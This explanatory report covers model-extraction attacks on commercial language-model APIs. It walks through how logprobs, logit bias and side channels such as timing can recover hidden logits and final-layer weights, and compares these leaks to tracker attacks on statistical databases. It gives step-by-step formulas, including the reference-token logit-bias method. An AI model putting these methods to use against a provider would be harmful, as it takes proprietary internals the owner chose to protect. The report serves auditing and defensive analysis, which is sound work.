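# How combinations of API outputs reveal a model's hidden internals, and how to audit for it

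## What a model API shows and what it hides

An application programming interface, or API, lets one computer program use another over a network. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models through APIs. A customer's program sends text, and the company runs the model on it and sends back a reply. The model's weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training) stay on the company's machines, along with the details of its design and the filters around it.

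Depending on the model, an API customer may see, along with the reply, how probable each word was, how many words the system processed, why it stopped and how long it took. Most of these signals are harmless alone, but together they can reveal things the company meant to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), for example, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20 in queries. Since the 1970s, statisticians have worked on the similar problem of answering questions about groups of people without revealing facts about any one of them. Their methods, called inference control, stop database users from deducing protected values from permitted answers. How far that theory applies to language models affects which features a company can safely offer together.

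### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a bank runs a help assistant on a commercial model. When a customer types a question, the bank's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains the bank's instructions on tone, products and forbidden topics. The customer does not see these instructions, but they take precedence over whatever the customer writes, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the interface the company now recommends. The model's owner hides the weights from both the bank and its customers.

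Software then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI warns in a help page that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits. From the tokens, the model computes a hidden vector, a list of numbers that holds everything the last step will use to choose the next token. The length of this list is called the hidden dimension. The final layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden vector into one raw score per token, called a logit. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, with hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

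The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the system randomly samples one token according to them. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer. Many current models generate reasoning tokens this way before generating the answer.

A separate model, called a safety classifier, may screen the request or the answer and block it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that run while the model is generating. They can block the output, and the stream sometimes pauses for several seconds while they review it. Output that isn't blocked goes to the bank, which passes it on to its customer.

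### The last step in numbers

Carlini and colleagues describe the end of this process with a short formula, which in simplified notation is p = softmax(W h). Here h is the hidden vector, W the final layer and p the list of probabilities. The product W h is the list of logits z, and softmax gives token i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

where n is the size of the vocabulary. Take a toy model with three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and a hidden dimension of two. Let h be (1, 1), and let the rows of W be (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Multiplying each row by h, entry by entry, and adding up gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 11.11, so "yes" has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. The logprob of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability.

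| | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Logprob | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |
| Probability after adding 5 to every logit | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability with a logit bias of −1 on "yes" | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(5), or about 148. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each probability, so it cancels. Logprobs therefore reveal the differences between logits but not their common level. For example, the logprobs −0.41 for "yes" and −1.41 for "no" show that their logits differ by 1.

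The bottom two rows of the table show settings that some APIs let the user change. A logit bias adds a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. Temperature rescales all the logits, written as softmax(z / τ) in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A larger τ flattens the distribution, and τ = 1 leaves it unchanged.

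The bias also raises the probability of "no" from 0.245 to 0.422, although the logit for "no" has not changed. The denominator of every probability is a sum over all tokens, so the number an API reports for one token depends on the logits of all the others, including tokens the API never lists.

A top-K rule, which limits the interface to showing scores for the K most likely tokens, does not remove that dependence. With K = 2 in the toy model, a user sees 0.665 and 0.245 and can find the third probability by subtracting both from 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same subtraction gives only the combined probability of all the unlisted tokens, which provides much less information but still some.

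### Visible signals and hidden parts

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older chat interface, lists the most signals. A developer can request the logprob of each generated token and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The API returns the placeholder −9999 in place of the logprob for a token outside the top 20. The developer can also set logit biases between −100 and 100 (−100 effectively bans a token and 100 effectively forces it), choose a temperature between 0 and 2, and request up to 128 answers to one prompt. Some models do not accept every parameter.

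Each reply includes token counts for the prompt, the answer and the reasoning. It also includes a stop reason, which can show that a content filter left something out. If the model itself refuses, the refusal appears in a separate field. Anthropic likewise attaches structured details to a refusal, which can include a code that makes a retry on another model cheaper. So a program can often tell a refusal from an ordinary answer without reading the text.

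Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers can request moderation scores for the input and the output in the same response. The scores come from a moderation model that the developer names in the request. For the cyber and biology classifiers, OpenAI mentions only blocked and delayed requests, so a user learns that a classifier fired but not how close the decision was.

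An API can reveal some information about a model's reasoning without showing the full text. OpenAI gives developers the reasoning tokens in encrypted form so they can pass them back in later turns, and the token counts show how many there are. For Anthropic's Claude models, an April 2026 post on a developer forum, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Opus 4.7 hides its reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. One forum post is thin evidence, but the change it describes is at least consistent with OpenAI's practice.

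Response time belongs on the list too, though no company sells it as a feature. Carlini and colleagues assumed an API that leaks nothing through timing, while Ellis and colleagues used timing, arguing that a provider cannot easily hide it. Timing is the standard example of a side channel, which leaks information through the way a system produces an answer, whatever the answer contains. Packet size is another side channel, and OpenAI by default pads the pieces of a streamed answer with random characters to even out their sizes.

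A model API hides the weights, the architecture, the classifiers and the system prompt. In its technical report on GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues quote, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. It also did not disclose the hidden dimension, a single number that tends to increase with a model's total size.

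### What the main APIs offer in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how many of these outputs APIs still offer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, and in July 2026 Ellis and colleagues wrote that most commercial providers now expose only the score of the token the model chose and do not allow logit bias. Three months earlier, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) had reported in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that the top 20 probabilities were available for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the top five for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and none for GPT-5 or Claude. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation differs from both accounts. It lists different outputs depending on the model and sometimes on a setting within it.

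OpenAI has restricted its strongest models the most. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove both from any request whose reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, which implies that they will return logprobs once a developer switches reasoning off, presumably up to the usual limit of 20. The rule may or may not extend to GPT-6.2 Astra, the example model in the latest version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion*.

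It is unclear which GPT-6 models, if any, accept a logit bias. Logit bias is not among the parameters that GPT-6 developers must remove, and OpenAI still documents it for the chat interface, with the warning that support differs between models. It is therefore too strong to say that OpenAI's users can no longer bias logits. OpenAI is also retiring its older, more open models. The announced shutdown date for GPT-4 was October 23, 2026, and the date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027.

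If the April table is right, Claude returns no probabilities. Liu and colleagues also say users can control its decoding, but that is no longer true of the newest models. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, along with two related settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Reasoning is always on, and the API rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's answer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also lists forced tool calls among the rejected requests.

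For Gemini and Azure the evidence is second-hand and eight months old, and those two entries deserve less confidence than the rest.

| Model or service | Token probabilities | Temperature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Fixed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | By implication up to 20, with reasoning off | By implication adjustable, with reasoning off | OpenAI |
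| Claude Fable 5.2 | None (April entry for Claude in general) | Fixed | Liu and colleagues; Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Top 5 (April) | Adjustable (April) | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemini | Top 20 (April) | Adjustable (April) | Liu and colleagues |

The assumption that an API returns one logprob per token doesn't describe the market well. Claude and GPT-6 Astra return less than that, and several cheaper models appear to return more. The assumption is more defensible as a description of what an attacker has to work with, since a method that works with one logprob per token will also work with 20. But the method won't work on a model that returns no logprobs, except through timing.

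### The statistical database

A statistical database answers questions about groups of records while keeping the individual records secret. For example, an employer might let analysts ask for the total pay of any large group of staff but never for the pay of one person. The group that an answer covers is called its query set. Suppose an analyst asks for the total pay of all ten people in a department and gets 520,000, then asks for the total without the department head and gets 430,000. Neither answer reveals the head's pay by itself, but the difference between them does: 90,000. Researchers call this a compromise, meaning roughly that the answers so far have fixed a protected value. A ban on questions about single people would not prevent it, because both questions were about groups.

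A model API has much the same structure, with logits and weights in place of salaries. Each reply is a function of them, and a provider that checks its features one by one can miss what they reveal together. Two logprobs from the same request both contain the logarithm of the same sum over the vocabulary, so subtracting one from the other removes it, just as subtraction removed the nine colleagues from the payroll. Unlike salaries, which stay fixed between questions, the hidden vector changes with every prompt. The logits also all come from one short vector, while one person's pay need not determine anyone else's. In the toy model, three logits come from only two hidden numbers, so anyone who knows W can compute the logit of "maybe" as twice the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes".

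## What counts as a leak

In the payroll example, one subtraction exposed a salary. Exposing other secrets takes a dozen answers, combined in a way that nobody would find by eye, so a useful definition of a leak can't depend on the method. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) gives such a definition. In it, a database is a list of n values, and a query is a function of that list, such as the sum of some of its entries. A set of answers compromises the database if some entry that the user did not already know has the same value in every database that would give those answers.

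### Nine donors and twelve totals

Dobkin and colleagues illustrate the definition with a record of political donations. Each of nine donors has an industry, a political leaning, a region and a level of favouritism from the administration. Users can ask only for the total donated by everyone who shares one of these attributes. That allows twelve queries, each covering three donors.

| Group | Donors | Total ($) |
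|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1, 2, 3 | 270,000 |
| Sugar | 4, 5, 6 | 120,000 |
| Oil | 7, 8, 9 | 540,000 |
| Democrats | 1, 4, 7 | 186,000 |
| Republicans | 2, 5, 8 | 564,000 |
| Independents | 3, 6, 9 | 180,000 |
| High favouritism | 1, 6, 8 | 510,000 |
| Medium favouritism | 2, 4, 9 | 246,000 |
| Low favouritism | 3, 5, 7 | 174,000 |
| Northeast | 1, 4, 5 | 90,000 |
| West | 2, 6, 9 | 330,000 |
| South | 3, 7, 8 | 510,000 |

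These totals reveal that donor 1 gave $60,000, and the other eight donations follow as well. Dobkin and colleagues leave out the working. One way to get there is to add and subtract totals until everyone except donor 1 cancels:

9 × donor 1 = 2 × (steel + Democrats + high) + 3 × Northeast + independents + oil − 2 × medium − 3 × (South + sugar)

Donor 3, for example, counts twice through steel and once through the independents, and subtracting the South total three times removes all three counts. In thousands of dollars, the right-hand side is 1,932 + 270 + 180 + 540 − 492 − 1,890 = 540, and a ninth of that is 60.

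The database is compromised even if no user finds this formula, because the definition depends only on what the answers determine. When the answers are sums, the owner can test for a compromise by solving a system of linear equations.

Whether a set of answers counts as a leak also depends on what the user already knew. A user who knows that donor 1 gave $60,000 needs only two totals to find donor 6's contribution. Subtracting the Northeast total from the Sugar total shows that donor 6 gave $30,000 more than donor 1, or $90,000. The same two totals would not compromise the database for a user with no prior knowledge.

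### Ruling values out

That second user has still learned that donor 6 gave between $30,000 and $120,000. Donor 6 gave $30,000 more than donor 1, and no donation is negative, so $30,000 is the minimum. The maximum comes from the sugar total.

*The Tracker*, an article by Denning, Denning and Schwartz in the same journal issue, calls this kind of partial knowledge a negative compromise. A user achieves one by deducing only that someone's record does not hold a certain value, and achieves a positive compromise by deducing the value itself. In the article's example, learning that an employee called Baker contributed $100 to a political campaign is a positive compromise, and learning only that Baker did not contribute $200 is a negative one. The article calls a database secure only if neither kind of compromise is possible.

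Almost no useful database could meet that standard. The Northeast total alone shows that none of its three donors gave more than $90,000. A decade later, Adam and Wortmann's *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* adopted a more practical rule for numerical secrets. It counts a partial compromise when a user can estimate the value with a variance below a limit that the database administrator sets according to how sensitive the data are. This makes the definition of a leak partly a policy choice, which seems right for model APIs too, because an owner may not mind a rough estimate of a model's size but might worry about a rough copy of a safety classifier.

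### Weights that no answer can tell apart

The 1979 definition needs a change before it fits a neural network. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by 3. For an input of 1, it contributes 6. A neuron with weights of 4 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3 contributes the same amount for this and every other input, so no query can distinguish the two.

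In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) list this rescaling, reordering the neurons within a layer, and adding a dead neuron that never affects the output as changes that leave a network's behaviour the same. They conclude that an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can at best identify the set of equivalent networks that includes the original.

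The 1979 definition, applied to each weight separately, would therefore not count the two weights in the example as compromised, even if an attacker could reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. It makes more sense to say that answers compromise a model when every model consistent with them is equivalent to the original. Answers can also compromise a single quantity that has the same value in all the equivalent models, such as the product of the two weights in the example, which is 6.

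Language models have further equivalences because they are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each token draw information from others through several parallel "heads". In basic attention, each head scores pairs of tokens using two matrices, and only their product affects the scores, so a change to one matrix can cancel a change to the other. The same is true of two more matrices, which carry the information.

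Most current models also use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between the two scoring matrices. The rotation depends on how far apart the tokens are. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer changes to the scoring matrices cancel out with this rotation in place. For a head that works with vectors of 128 numbers, the rotation reduces the freedom in the scoring matrices from 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128. The other pair of matrices keeps all 16,384, and the order of the heads remains arbitrary. A model's design therefore affects how much an attacker could learn about its weights even in principle, but much ambiguity remains either way.

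A similar result holds for the hidden vectors. Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every token after every possible input. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof that one model's hidden vectors are then an invertible linear transformation of the other's, provided that the vectors of at least one model span the whole space. This is consistent with Carlini and colleagues recovering the final layer only up to a change of coordinates.

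### Four ways to succeed at copying a model

Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible goals of model extraction from the most demanding to the least.

| Goal | What the copy has to match |
|---|---|
| Exact recovery | The architecture and every weight |
| Recovery up to equivalence | The original's output on every possible input |
| Fidelity | The original's output on a chosen range of inputs, mistakes included |
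| Accuracy | The correct answers to a task |

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. Suppose a model answers eight out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly. A copy that gives the same ten answers has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy, while a copy that gets all ten right has 80% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Someone who wants a free substitute for the model would prefer the second copy, but studying the original's weaknesses requires the first.

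Papers define "fidelity" differently. Jagielski and colleagues use it for agreement on a chosen range of inputs, while Carlini and colleagues use it for near-equality on all inputs, which the table calls recovery up to equivalence. In this report, "fidelity" has the first, weaker meaning.

High fidelity doesn't show that an attacker has recovered anything about the model's internals. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while no linear transformation relates their hidden vectors. They also found that some image classifiers performed about equally well but had very different internals. Similar outputs do guarantee similar internals when similarity between outputs is measured with a stricter distance they defined.

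*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn to imitate a model from its full list of logits, if a large table of those logits has approximately low rank. The algorithm builds a simpler model that copies the original's behaviour without recovering its weights. The proof requires the error of the low-rank approximation to fall much faster as rank increases than it did in the paper's measurements of a real model, so it does not yet guarantee success against commercial systems.

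Recovery up to equivalence can also be out of reach because it takes too many queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to search for the few inputs that give a nonzero output. With 8-bit inputs and a single layer of 12 neurons, the search can take around 256^4 queries, or about 4 billion. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, even given both sets of weights. These are worst cases, and real models may be much easier. Still, the owner of a neural network has no test for compromise as general as the simple one available to the owner of a donation database.

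### The identified set

The identified set, an idea from econometrics, gives a more graded measure of a leak. It contains every value of a secret that is consistent with what a user has observed. Once a user has seen the sugar and Northeast totals, the identified set for donor 6 runs from $30,000 to $120,000. Every negative compromise removes values from the set, and a positive compromise leaves only one.

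*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) applied this idea to language models. The secret is the full list of next-token probabilities at one position in a text. The API shows the raw logits of the K most likely tokens and hides the rest, so the user knows only that no hidden logit is larger than the smallest visible one.

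Nie and colleagues measure the size of the identified set by the greatest distance between any two probability lists in it. For distance they use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two lists can give to the same group of tokens. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. The size of the set is then exactly

U_K = (V − K) exp(t) / [Z + (V − K) exp(t)]

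where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, K is the number of visible tokens, t is the smallest visible logit, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the visible logits.

U_K is the largest share of the total probability that the hidden tokens could hold, because each of the V − K hidden tokens contributes at most exp(t) to the softmax denominator. The smallest share is zero, or arbitrarily close to it. The visible tokens keep the same proportions to each other in every candidate list, so two lists are at most as far apart as the larger of their two hidden shares. A list with a hidden share of zero and a list with the maximum hidden share are exactly U_K apart.

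In the earlier toy model, the logits for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 2, 1 and 0. If the API shows the top two, then t = 1, Z = 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and

U_2 = 2.72 / (10.11 + 2.72) = 0.212

The user can conclude that "maybe" has a probability between 0 and 0.212 (the true value is 0.090) and that "yes" has a probability between 0.576 and 0.731. With 1,000 hidden tokens instead of one, U_2 would be 0.996, because the formula allows for the extreme case in which all 1,000 tie with "no".

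Real vocabularies are far larger than that, so the measured values are high. Nie and colleagues took Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, trained it further on mathematics, and calculated U_K at 3,200 positions. The average was 0.908 at K = 20 and 0.809 at K = 100. U_K can't exceed 1, so with a standard deviation of 0.237 at K = 20, it must have been far below the average at some positions, presumably because the model was nearly certain of the next token.

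These figures overstate the protection that many real APIs offer. An API that returns normalised logprobs instead of raw logits also reveals the combined probability of the hidden tokens. With a large vocabulary, the size of the identified set then equals this hidden probability, which averaged 0.176 at K = 20.

Prior knowledge shrinks the set here too. Suppose the user has the public model that a company trained further to make its own, and assumes that this training raised no hidden logit by more than 1. At K = 20, the average bound for raw logits then falls from 0.908 to 0.492. The assumption is risky, because even a looser limit of 5, which gives a bound of 0.752, was wrong at 21% of positions in the mathematics model.

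The result covers one position in one prompt and assumes the user cannot apply a logit bias. Nie and colleagues extend it to several positions only if the user fixes all the queries in advance and nothing links the positions. They leave open how much a user could learn by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

This is a serious limitation, because the logits at different positions all come from the same final layer. In the toy model, the range from 0 to 0.212 would narrow to the single value 0.090 for a user who knew that layer. A high U_K is therefore weak evidence of what many queries could reveal together. Nie and colleagues themselves found that generated text can pass on a skill without any logits.

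### Four assumptions behind the database theory

The database theory assumes the secret is a fixed set of values. Denning and colleagues assume that nobody changes or deletes a record while a user tries to compromise the database. Adam and Wortmann warn that frequent new versions of a database make protection harder, because users can exploit the differences between versions. A model's weights stay fixed between updates, but its hidden vectors do not, and a developer can rewrite a system prompt at any time.

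The theory also assumes that each answer is a known function of the secret values. Anyone asking for the steel total knows it is the sum of three particular donations. But an API user who knows the softmax formula often knows little about the network that produces the hidden vector, and a text reply is a random sample. The owner may also alter the answers. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025), a general theory of model stealing, represents each answer as the model's true output plus a disturbance that the owner can add as a defence.

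A third assumption is that the user has only the answers and what they already knew. Adam and Wortmann assume that passwords and other access controls work, so nobody can read the records directly. Carlini and colleagues make a similar assumption about models when they exclude timing. A real API also exposes refusals, token counts and delays, any of which might depend on something the company wants to hide.

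Finally, the theory assumes that an owner can give useful answers and still keep the secret. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, describe this as the goal of a statistical database and admit that it is hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues point out that an owner could defeat every attack by returning pure noise, but honest customers would then get nothing of value. A census office can at least separate the facts about groups that it wants to publish from the facts about individuals that it wants to protect. This is harder for an AI company, because the behaviour its customers pay for is also what a competitor would want to copy.

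## Trackers: blocked answers computed from allowed ones

To publish useful totals while protecting individuals, an owner might start by refusing questions about very small groups. The owner must also refuse questions about very large groups, because a total that leaves out only one person allows the same subtraction as in the payroll example.

Together, these two refusals mean that the system answers a question about a database of n records only if its query set holds between k and n − k records, where the owner chooses k. Denning and Schlorer call this one of the earliest controls of its kind and trivial to implement, since the system only has to count the records in the current query set. They add that users can easily get around it when it is the only protection. Users do this with a tracker, a query condition that pads a forbidden query until the system allows it. They then subtract the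 padding from the result.

Denning and colleagues demonstrate trackers on a fictional college with 12 members.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($000) | Political contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
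| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

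Suppose k is 2, so the system answers questions about groups of two to ten people. A user knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor and wants to know her salary. Dodd is the only person who fits that description, so the system refuses to give the salary total for that group.

### The individual tracker

Schlorer (1975), in *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank*, described a way around such refusals. The user splits the description into two parts, A ("female") and B ("computer science professor"), and asks about two larger groups: all the women, and all the women who are not computer science professors. The condition for the smaller of these groups, "A and not B", is the individual tracker. For any count or sum q,

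q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B)

The college has five women, and four of them are not computer science professors. The difference is 1, which confirms that the description fits only one person. The five women earn $90,000 in total and the other four earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

Schlorer's version used only counts, so the user had to guess the salary and test each guess. For Dodd, a guess of $25,000 gives a count of 0, and $15,000 gives 1. Denning and colleagues credit the faster version, which uses sums, to another researcher, Palme.

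If the groups in the two questions are also too small, the user can add the same unrelated people to both, and they cancel in the subtraction. Denning and Schlorer describe a simpler case in which a user pads a group of one with seven other records, learns that the padded group has eight members, and subtracts the seven.

An individual tracker works only for a user who already knows enough to single someone out. A user who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can't distinguish her from Irons, and can learn that one of the two earns $15,000 but not which one. In practice, a user may not need to know much. In a medical database that Schlorer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Ten characteristics can be split in 2^10, or 1,024, ways, which limits how long the search for a tracker can take.

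### The general tracker

A user needs a new individual tracker for each person. Denning and colleagues found that a single condition, called a general tracker, can be used to compute every blocked answer in the database, even by a user who knows nothing about anyone in it. Any condition T that matches between 2k and n − 2k records is a general tracker.

The user first finds the total over all records, Q, by adding q(T) and q(not T). If C is a condition that matches too few records, the blocked answer is then

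q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

This works because everyone in the database matches either T or "not T". People outside C therefore appear in exactly one of the two padded groups, while people in C appear in both. Adding the two answers counts everyone once and the people in C a second time, so subtracting Q leaves the count for C.

The limits on T ensure that the system will answer. Since C has fewer than k members and T has at most n − 2k, their union has fewer than n − k. The same is true of the union of C and "not T", because "not T" also matches between 2k and n − 2k records.

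In the college example, a general tracker has to match between four and eight people. (The article gives the upper limit as nine, apparently by mistake.) "Male" matches seven, so it qualifies. The user asks about four groups, all of an allowed size.

| Group | People | Total salary ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | 104 |
| Women | 5 | 90 |
| Men and female computer science professors | 8 | 119 |
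| Women, including female computer science professors | 5 | 90 |

The top two rows show that the college has 12 members, who earn $194,000 in total. The number of female computer science professors is 8 + 5 − 12 = 1. Dodd's salary, in thousands of dollars, is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

The method also works for groups that are too large. Eleven people in the college are men or professors, and the system won't reveal their combined political contributions. Irons is the only person outside that group, so the user applies the formula to her and gets 695 + 510 − 1,195 = 10. Subtracting her $10 from the total of $1,195 gives the blocked answer, $1,185. Each blocked answer takes at most six queries, and the user can reuse the two that establish Q for later answers.

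### Why size limits rarely help

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists if the database has at least 4k records and its attributes divide them into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes, because some combination of that many classes has the right size. With fewer classes, there may be no general tracker. For example, if k is 2 and eight records fall into classes of one, one, one and five, a general tracker would have to match exactly four records, and no combination of classes does.

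Databases without a tracker are rare. Denning and colleagues calculate that a database with only nine records has less than a 1% chance of having no tracker, assuming that records fall into classes independently and with equal probability. That chance drops quickly as the database grows. Trackers also seem easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Schlorer's result that more than 99% of possible query sets often correspond to trackers when all the values of each attribute are equally common. Values are rarely that evenly distributed in real databases, and they acknowledge that nobody had made a definitive study of such databases. In the college database, though, five of the eight groups defined by a single sex, department or position are general trackers.

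The owner could respond by raising k. Once k is more than a quarter of n, 2k exceeds n − 2k, so no condition can satisfy both limits. But Denning and colleagues also found a double tracker, a pair of conditions in which everyone who matches the first also matches the second. It works for k up to n/3.

With k = 4, the system answers questions only about groups of four to eight people, and no condition in the college's data meets the stricter limits for a general tracker. "Mathematics" and "professor" form a double tracker, because all four members of the mathematics department are professors. The full formula has four terms, but two cancel in Dodd's case because she is not in mathematics. The mathematics department contributed $900, and the department plus Dodd contributed $950, so she gave $50.

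Denning and colleagues did not determine whether any general method works when k is above n/3. But individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to n/2, where the system refuses almost every question. The variety that makes a database useful for statistics also makes a tracker more likely. The researchers conclude that an owner can't promise both complete secrecy and exact statistics for arbitrary groups.

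### How a logit bias exposed hidden tokens

A top-K rule also hides some answers and allows others. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of as many as 300 tokens. OpenAI's example for developers is discouraging the word "pot", so that a model writing about soup might choose "saucepan". But at the time, the bias also changed the logprobs that the API returned, so a user could push a hidden token into the visible top five.

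The logprob that then appeared was not the token's original one. It included the bias, and the bias had also changed the softmax denominator. Carlini and colleagues eliminated both effects by comparing the token with a reference token, the one that was most likely before the bias. Let z_i and z_R be the original logits of the hidden token and the reference token, B the bias on the hidden token, and L the logarithm of the new denominator. The API returns the logprobs

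y_i = z_i + B − L

y_R = z_R − L

Subtracting one from the other removes L, and subtracting B as well leaves the difference between the original logits:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Carlini and colleagues print this identity with the wrong sign in front of B, although their definitions lead to the version above. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same leak at about the same time, and their paper *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) gives an equivalent formula with the correct sign.

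We can check this on the toy model with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe". Suppose its API shows the top two tokens, normally "yes" and "no", and a user adds a bias of 3 to "maybe".

| | "yes" (reference) | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit after the bias | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logprob after the bias | −1.41 | −2.41 | −0.41 |
| Visible after the bias? | Yes | No | Yes |

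The identity gives −0.41 + 1.41 − 3 = −2, the true difference between the logits of "maybe" and "yes". With the sign as printed in the paper, the result would be 4. This comparison also works when many tokens are hidden, unlike subtracting the visible probabilities from 1.

In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the comparison recovered four logits per request, to about 23 bits of precision. They also tried a method without a reference token. It should have recovered five logits per request but recovered fewer than two, with half the precision, because the calculation amplified small rounding errors. Finlayson and colleagues had the same problem. They estimated that, for a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary, the reference-token method would need 25,000 requests to recover every token's probability at one position in a text.

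Nie and colleagues found a large identified set under a top-20 rule, but a bias that affects the returned logprobs shrinks that set to almost a single list. Combining many such lists also reveals information about the model's final layer.

The common level of the logits still cancels in exact arithmetic, but Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that floating-point rounding can reveal it. They also showed that subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias suppresses this leak.

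### Comparing the two methods

Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues present their method as a tracker. The resemblance is an analogy, but a fairly close one.

| | General tracker | Logit bias with a reference token |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule hides | Answers about fewer than k or more than n − k records | Logprobs of tokens outside the top K |
| What the user pads | The query set, with records that match T or "not T" | The hidden token's logit, with the number B |
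| What cancels | The records outside C | The softmax denominator |
| What the user must know in advance | A condition T that matches between 2k and n − 2k records | A reference token that stays visible, and a large enough B |
| What the user learns | The exact blocked answer | The difference between two logits |

The padding is easier to remove in the logit-bias case because the API user chooses the bias B, whereas a database user has to run queries to find out how much the men in the college earn. The only unknown left to eliminate is the softmax denominator, which shifts every logprob in the same reply by the same amount.

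Both methods need the secret to stay the same between questions, which is not guaranteed with a model. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They could still match up the replies, but with four possible versions of each answer, their estimate of the requests needed rose from 25,000 to 133,000.

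The n/4 limit has no counterpart in the logit-bias case. Padding can make a query set too large for the system to answer, so raising k narrows the range of sizes a tracker can have, until no tracker is possible. By contrast, the API doesn't withhold a token for being too likely, however large the bias. Lowering K from 20 to 5 reduces the number of hidden tokens recovered per request from 19 to 4, but it doesn't stop the method. The comparison fails only at K = 1, because the reply can't include both of the tokens being compared. Even then, Carlini and colleagues found another calculation that recovers logits, with about 6 bits of precision.

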